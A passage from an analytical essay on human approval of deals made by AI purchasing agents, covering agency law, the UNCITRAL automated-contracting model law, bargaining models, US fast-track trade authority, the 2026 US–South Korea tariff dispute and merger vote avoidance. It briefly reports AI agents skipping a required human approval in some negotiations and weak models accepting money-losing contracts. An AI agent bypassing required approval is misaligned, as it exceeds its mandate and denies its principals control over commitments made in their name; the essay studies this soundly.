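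Mik doubts that this is necessary, since the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. Apparent authority also requires the other side to think that it is dealing with an agent and a separate principal. People who use a shop's chatbot may see only the shop. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik thinks the doctrine would be even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other, because it depends on what the other side believed.

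Either view leaves the company in the example exposed. On DeMott's, it may have to honour the order because the agent appeared to have authority. On Mik's, it may have to honour the order because its own tool accepted it. The company is also worse off than with a human buyer, who has a duty to stay within their actual authority and may have to cover the loss. An AI agent has no assets to pay with. (Delaware has proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026).)

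### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024 the United Nations' commission on trade law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template that has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The official edition, UNCITRAL (2025), includes a guide to each article. The starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

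Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, so the company can't cancel the $15,000 order just because no employee saw it. But according to the guide, a contract may still be invalid on other grounds, such as a contractual requirement that a human be involved. An approval rule that both sides have agreed to can therefore still apply under Article 5.

Article 7 determines who is treated as having made an acceptance. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure governs. Otherwise the acceptance is attributed to the person who used the system, even if the result was unexpected. The guide leaves agency law in place, so that person may still be acting for someone else.

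Countries can also choose to enact Article 8, which offers a limited exception. The supplier could not rely on the acceptance if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If the supplier had never heard of the approval rule, the second condition usually wouldn't be met and the order would stand. The first may also be hard to meet, because a company that knows some models skip a required approval in a fifth of negotiations can hardly call a skipped approval unforeseeable.

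American law already has something like Article 5. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that the act applies when an AI agent makes a purchase by mistake. Ohio's version, available on the legal database Trellis, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms.

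### Writing the approval rule into the contract

The Restatement and the model law both give weight to what the other side knows or has agreed to, so an approval rule is safest in an agreement between the two principals. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have drafted clauses for this purpose with UNCITRAL. Their May 2026 text is a working draft that the European Law Institute (ELI) has not adopted.

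Each side promises to configure its system within limits stated in the contract. The parties can then agree that an action outside those limits doesn't bind the side whose system took it. If the limits required approval for the company's orders above $10,000, the supplier would bear the risk that the company's agent skipped it, and so would have reason to check for approval before shipping. In other versions, the order stands unless the company objects promptly, or unless both parties agree to release the company.

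In another clause, both sides promise not to contest a deal solely because the system acted without human supervision. This suits companies that want their agents to close deals on their own, but it could weaken a principal's position. A company that signed it without listing its approval rule elsewhere would have given up its most obvious objection to the $15,000 order.

Consumers rarely negotiate such contracts, so they would depend more on legislation. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the current rules need updating, partly because they assume that humans make the decisions. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and a requirement that they act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). If a public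 registry recorded whether an agent needs approval, sellers could check there.

The European Law Institute published model rules for consumers' digital assistants in May 2025. The rules limit a consumer's responsibility when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). At the webinar, a European Commission official warned that some of the rules may be too rigid and could hold back innovation. The rules would also require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to an assistant's actions, or opt out entirely. If every assistant had to wait for confirmation, a seller would know without being told that no assistant could close a deal alone. But suppliers could instead let a deal go ahead unless the consumer objects, so the seller would still have to find out which kind of assistant it was facing.

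## Whether counterparties press to remove approval for the sake of speed

A seller who learns that a buyer's assistant needs a human's approval can accept the delay or ask the human to remove the requirement. How much the seller would give up to have it removed depends on whether approval only shifts value from one side to the other or also destroys some through delay and failed deals.

### What it is worth to drop approval

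Suppose again that X and Y are dividing 100 units and would split them evenly without ratifiers. If X knows that Y's ratifiers will accept no less than 60, the need for their approval moves 10 units from X to Y. X would give up to 10 units to remove the requirement, and Y would want at least 10 to agree. They could therefore settle only on exactly 10, which would leave neither better off, so the trouble of arranging the trade is enough to rule it out.

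The outcome changes when X knows only that the floor is between 40 and 80. X then offers 70 and a quarter of deals fail, so X averages 22.5 units and Y 52.5. An even split without approval would give X 27.5 units more and Y 2.5 less. Both would therefore do better if X paid Y anything between 2.5 and 27.5 units in advance to drop the requirement. That range is 25 units wide because failed deals waste an average of 25 units. With a payment of 15, for example, X would end up with 35 and Y with 65.

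Slow approval has the same effect. In the table, X knows the floor is 60, but the deal loses value while both sides wait for the ratifiers to answer.

| Value lost while waiting | X with approval | Y with approval | Least Y would take to drop it | Most X would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 59.4 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 36 | 54 | 4 | 14 |
| 20% | 32 | 48 | 0 | 18 |

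If waiting for approval destroys 20 percent of the value, Y is 2 units better off without the requirement, even if X pays nothing. A clear, quick requirement is therefore harder to buy out than a slow or unpredictable one.

Y may do better still by fixing the requirement. If Y can prove a floor above 70 whenever it has one, and otherwise keeps quiet, no deal fails and Y averages 71.25 units to X's 28.75. Dropping approval would then only move 21.25 units from Y to X, so X has nothing to offer that Y should accept.

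This assumes that Y's agent can hold out for 50 units without the approval requirement. If the agent would settle for 20, dropping approval loses Y 32.5 units instead of 2.5. A principal who overrates the agent and accepts 15 units for the waiver ends up with 35, compared with 52.5 under the old arrangement. Principals with the weakest agents have the most to lose from a waiver, and Project Deal suggests that they may not know their agents are weak.

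Someone also has to agree to remove the approval requirement. Legislators who would rather have no deal than 50 units are unlikely to give up their vote just because the government has received something in return. The person behind an AI agent, however, is both principal and ratifier, and can accept the payment and change the approval setting immediately.

### The promise of an up-or-down vote

Putnam says opponents may demand "negotiating room" in advance. America's trading partners once went further and asked for a change in how Congress approves trade agreements.

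*Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2007) traces the arrangement back to 1934, when Congress allowed the president to put tariff cuts into effect by proclamation, without a later vote. Congress granted that power again in 1962 for the Kennedy Round, a set of world trade talks that ended in 1967. But the resulting agreement also covered antidumping rules and how customs officers valued goods, and some members of Congress complained that the president had exceeded his authority.

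One American concession was to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule that based the duty on certain imports on the price of competing American products, but Congress refused to approve the change. Putnam treats this as a classic case of a negotiator who could not guarantee ratification. He says many people concluded that piecemeal approval by Congress would hamper any new negotiation.

Before the next round, the Senate Finance Committee reported that America's trading partners had "expressed an unwillingness to negotiate without some assurances" that Congress would consider the result within a definite time. Evidence of such pressure is rarely more direct, but this comes from the American side, which may have found foreign complaints useful in arguing for the bill.

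The Trade Act of 1974 provided the assurances. Under this procedure, later called fast-track authority, Congress can't amend a trade agreement that the president submits. Each chamber may debate it for at most 20 hours, and Congress has to finish considering it within 90 legislative days. In return, the president must state the aims of the negotiations, consult Congress during the talks and complete them by a deadline.

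Congress kept its vote, so foreign governments still had to offer terms that a majority in Congress would accept. It also gained power in one respect, because agreements on matters other than tariffs could no longer take effect by proclamation. The partners obtained protection from amendments and indefinite delay. Under the buy-out calculation, these are the parts of a ratification requirement that both sides should be most willing to give up.

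Fast-track authority lasts only a few years at a time, so Congress has repeatedly had to decide whether to renew it. The House denied it to President Clinton by 243 votes to 180 in 1998, and approved it for President Bush by only 215 to 212 in 2002. *Fast-Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2012), the published version of the earlier paper, models the decision as a choice of negotiator. The president in effect represents the country under fast track, but otherwise foreign governments have to satisfy the majority in Congress, which can rewrite whatever the president signs.

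Legislators whose districts compete with imports have reason to vote against fast track, since they want less trade liberalisation than the president does. Legislators from exporting districts face a harder choice, because they want an agreement but a protectionist majority in Congress may extract larger concessions from the other country than an eager president would. Suppose the president would win 50 units for the United States and Congress would win 60. A legislator from an exporting district should then oppose fast track, unless there is more than a one in six chance that the other country will refuse to negotiate without it.

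The voting record fits this account. Conconi and colleagues examined every vote on fast-track authority from 1974 to 2002 and found that legislators were less likely to support it the more their districts specialised in industries that compete with imports. The votes of less protectionist members depended on how protectionist the majority was. So legislators seem to have treated their power to amend as leverage, though the votes don't show whether it won better terms.

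In a 2008 summary for VoxEU, the three economists use Chile to illustrate the risk of driving partners away. Chile did not complete a trade agreement with the United States during the eight years without fast track, but did so in 2003, soon after Congress renewed it. When the economists wrote, the United States had negotiated all of its free trade agreements since 1974 under fast track, except the one with Jordan.

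Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, objects that trade agreements multiplied under every arrangement, including from 1967 to 1975 and from 1995 to 2002, when Congress delegated none of its authority. Presidents probably also ask for fast track when they already have willing partners, which would make the authority look more important than it is. The Jordanian agreement shows that fast track isn't indispensable, but very few large agreements have been completed without it since 1974.

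A promise of quick approval can also lapse after the other side has relied on it. In April 2008, Congress suspended the 90-day limit for an agreement that Colombia had already signed. X should therefore concede less in return for a promise of speed if Y's ratifiers can change their minds, and may insist on withholding its concessions until the ratifiers have voted.

### Winning over the ratifiers, or threatening them

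A counterparty can also leave the approval requirement in place and try to get the approvers to accept terms they would otherwise reject. Putnam describes how the International Monetary Fund did this in its 1977 negotiations with Italy. Unions and left-wing parties strongly opposed the Fund's first demands for austerity. The Fund's negotiator consulted them directly, then redesigned the proposal around long-term investment and recovery without giving up the short-term demands. The Communists backed the new version at first, but their support later collapsed in a dispute within the party.

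Threats can also lower the minimum that ratifiers will accept. Suppose Y's ratifiers would refuse anything below 60 units if refusal left things as they were. If X can impose a 20-unit penalty on Y for refusing, the same ratifiers should accept 40. X loses nothing if they give in. If they don't, X has to carry out a threat that may hurt it too, or admit that it was bluffing.

The United States used such a threat against South Korea in January 2026. The two governments had agreed the previous November that South Korea would invest $350 billion in American industries and that Washington would lower its tariffs from 25 to 15 percent. Boak and Kim (2026) pointed out in *Trump threatens to hike tariffs on South Korea* that President Trump had imposed the tariffs by declaring an economic emergency, without going through Congress, while the South Korean government needed legislation. Only South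 Korea's legislature could therefore hold up the deal.

The United States had already lowered its tariffs on Korean cars and other goods, backdated to 1 November, after the government submitted the bill to the National Assembly. According to The Asia Business Daily's *White House Says "Temporary Tariffs Exempt Autos"*, the agreement made the tariff cut depend on the bill's submission, not its passage. This gave the Assembly little reason to hurry, and opposition members were worried about the effect of such large investments on the economy.

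On 26 January, Trump announced that tariffs on cars, timber, medicines and other goods would return to 25 percent because the legislature had not enacted the agreement, "which is their prerogative". By that evening the White House had not issued an order raising them, according to the Oman Observer's *Trump says he will raise tariffs on South Korea* (2026).

The Assembly passed the law on 12 March by 226 votes to 8. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that the threat had sped up the process. The vote came 45 days after the threat and 106 days after the bill's introduction.

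The threat's contribution to this is hard to judge because the situation changed before the vote. In February the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, including the 15 percent rate then in force on many Korean goods. Reuters' *S. Korea Honors $350 Billion US Investment Pledge Despite Nixing of Tariffs* (2026) describes the ruling as having nullified the leverage behind the pledge. But American tariffs on cars rested on a different law, and hours before the vote Washington opened a Section 301 investigation into 16 trading partners, which could lead to new tariffs. South Korean legislators may have been responding to the January threat or the new investigation, or they may have had a general wish not to provoke a much larger partner.

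Washington pressed for quick approval but did not demand that the Assembly give up its vote. The Assembly used its law to add safeguards. KEI's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026), from a Washington institute that represents a South Korean public body, lists a committee to oversee risk and another to assess whether each project makes commercial sense. The government can proceed with a project that fails this assessment only for reasons such as national security, and only with the consent of an Assembly committee.

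These conditions protect South Korea more than a simple approval would have, but they didn't change the $350 billion total. The limit of $20 billion a year was already in the November agreement, so the Assembly can't take credit for it. Son Sol of the small Progressive Party complained that the bill gave the legislature too little power to review and reject investments, according to the Associated Press' *South Korean lawmakers pass law to manage Seoul's pledge of $350 billion* (2026).

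The United States kept pressing South Korea after approval. By October, South Korea had put its first $2.4 billion into a gas-fired power plant in Texas. Ko (2026), in *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists*, reported that Trump was meanwhile threatening to double tariffs unless the country also joined a $54 billion gas project in Alaska. On 25 November, the United States proposed new tariffs over alleged excess manufacturing capacity. These would keep the combined rate within the agreed 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). But Lee (2026), in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*, reported that the rate could rise to 25 percent if South Korea failed to meet its commitments.

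So far, the proposed tariffs stay within the ceiling that South Korea paid for, but the threat of 25 percent has returned in another form. In the buy-out calculation, Y receives its units in advance and keeps them, whereas relief from a threat is worth much less because the side that made the threat can make it again.

### Managers who avoid their own shareholders

In the cases above, the counterparties pressed to remove the approval requirement. A negotiator may also want to avoid it, and can sometimes do so without the other side's help.

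A company buying another in the United States can easily avoid a vote of its own shareholders by paying partly in cash. American stock exchanges generally require a vote if the buyer issues new shares equal to 20 percent or more of those it already has. If a company with 100 million shares worth $10 each buys a rival for $250 million entirely in shares, it must issue 25 million and hold a vote. If it pays $60 million in cash and the rest in shares, it issues only 19 million and the managers can decide alone.

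Li, Liu and Wu (2018) found in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions* that buyers prepare to avoid a shareholder vote by issuing equity and cutting payouts to their shareholders, which gives them more cash for deals that mix cash and shares. Buyers were more likely to bypass the vote when the deal was risky, when large institutions owned little of the company, and when managers' and shareholders' interests differed more. Buyers that bypassed the vote made higher offers, and their share prices did worse when they announced the deal.

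Some of that difference must reflect the kind of manager who avoids a vote, since a careless buyer would probably overpay with or without one. Li and colleagues therefore also used the cut-off in the voting rule, much as Becht and colleagues did with the British one, and found that voting itself had a positive effect. The effect was concentrated among buyers where institutions owned more of the shares. Large investors can better judge a deal and have more reason to vote against a bad one, so this result fits the idea that approval works only when the ratifiers understand what they are approving.

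A seller benefits when a buyer avoids a shareholder vote, because it gets a higher price, and gets it sooner, without having to ask for it. Sellers may also prefer such buyers when they have a choice. When British buyers withdrew from deals that would have needed a vote, they usually lost to a rival that didn't need one. This doesn't show that sellers demand that buyers avoid a vote, but it does show that approval can disappear because both negotiators prefer to do without it, while the shareholders who lose as a result take no part in the negotiation.

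### Approval settings for AI agents

There are already technical and legal ways to remove approval from purchases by AI agents. The AP2 payment standard lets an agent buy within a mandate, and the European Law Institute's draft contract terms include a clause that waives objections to unsupervised deals.

These arrangements make it easy to drop approval, but they aren't evidence that sellers ask buyers to drop it. Such evidence would include a discount for buyers whose agents can accept at once, or supplier terms that exclude agents who have to check with someone. The claim that such terms will become common is a prediction based on incentives.

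Speed is a good reason to drop approval when deals are small. Suppose reviewing an order takes an employee ten minutes, which costs the company $10, and improves the price by 2 percent on average. The review pays for itself only on orders above $500. A company with 3,000 minor suppliers would need 500 hours to review one order from each. It will drop approval for most of them without any pressure from the suppliers, and lose very little.

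Companies can keep approval for orders above some limit, such as the $10,000 in the earlier example. But a limit can be avoided in the same way as the 20 percent rule for American mergers. To avoid a review, a supplier can offer two orders of $7,500 instead of one of $15,000, and an agent eager to finish may agree. The limit should therefore apply to the total the company buys from a supplier over a month, not to each order.

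Software can also take over some of the checking. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine language models conducted 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts without human approval, which the experimenters left out to test the models themselves. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-level models and none for the best. The paper recommends an automatic profit check for the weaker models. This check takes almost no time, so nobody could object that it slows the negotiation. But it blocks only deals that leave a side worse off than no deal. It would approve a deal giving Y 5 units out of 100, so it cannot replace a ratifier with a floor of 60.

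The same experiment shows that agents also cause delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and the extra rounds consumed between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains. That loss depends on how much value the experimenters assumed each round would destroy, an assumption they describe as a stress test, not an estimate of the real effect of waiting. Two programs can exchange three offers in a minute. In most purchases, neither that minute nor the hour a human takes to answer would destroy a fifth of the value.

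Patience was a powerful source of leverage. How patient the instructions made each side accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's settings explained in how agents divided the gains. A company can tell its agent to bargain as if there were no hurry, however much delay would actually hurt the company. A counterparty that keeps insisting on speed pushes the agent to be less patient, and an agent that takes the hurry seriously may concede more than the company would have lost by waiting. In the experiment, though, each side knew how patient the other was supposed to be, whereas a real supplier might not believe an agent that claims to be in no hurry.

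### Deadlines and rival buyers

A seller can get around approval without mentioning it by making an offer that expires in 60 seconds. An agent with a mandate can accept in time, but an agent that has to reach a sleeping human can't. How much the deadline matters depends on whether the seller will keep to it. If X would rather have 40 units than nothing, it will still want them the next morning, so Y loses little by letting the offer lapse. But Y may find that out only by risking the deal, and a principal who has lost one good bargain this way may switch approval off before the next.

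The threat is much more serious when the seller has someone else to deal with. In the buy-out calculation, X and Y can deal only with each other. Suppose X can get 45 units at once from another buyer whose agent needs no approval. X will refuse to take 40 from Y, and Y gets nothing unless its ratifier accepts 55 or less. X hasn't paid for a waiver or even asked for one. In a market with many similar buyers, a principal who insists on a high floor makes fewer purchases.

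Approval is probably most vulnerable where agents trade standard goods with many partners, but it provides little leverage there. A buyer who can get the same printer paper from ten suppliers doesn't need a stubborn ratifier to get a fair price. Approval matters more in a contract with a sole supplier or the sale of a business, where the other side can't easily go elsewhere. These deals already take days or weeks, so waiting a few hours for a human loses a much smaller share of their value.

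### Who chooses the setting

The company that supplies an AI agent may want to remove approval even when keeping it would benefit the customer. Suppose the supplier charges 1 unit for every deal its agent completes. With the uncertain floor, 75 of every 100 negotiations succeed, so it earns 75 units. Without approval, all 100 succeed and it earns 100. The supplier gains 25 units, but its customer loses 2.5 units per negotiation, or 250 in all, before paying the extra fees. A supplier paid according to how much it saves the customer would have a better reason to keep approval, but might still prefer an agent that closes deals quickly and looks convenient.

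The supplier also sets the default, and many users never change it. The supplier can therefore remove approval for thousands of principals at once, whereas a seller would have to persuade them one at a time. Managers who pay in cash to avoid a shareholder vote similarly decide whether someone else gets to approve a deal. How far AI companies will go in removing approval is still uncertain, since their reputations could suffer when an agent buys something absurd.

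Users may also resist giving up approval. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, more participants wanted the adviser again than the delegate. People who like to decide for themselves won't necessarily stop doing so for a small discount, but they may grow tired of being asked. Someone who approves forty purchases a week without reading them still delays each purchase but gets no protection from the approval step. They would do better with a careful mandate for the agent and two or three decisions that they actually consider.

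A principal asked to drop approval can learn the other side's motive by offering to answer faster. A supplier that only wants speed should be satisfied with a firm answer within the hour, much as America's trading partners accepted a vote by Congress once it had a deadline and allowed no amendments. A supplier that still objects probably expects better terms from the agent than from the principal.
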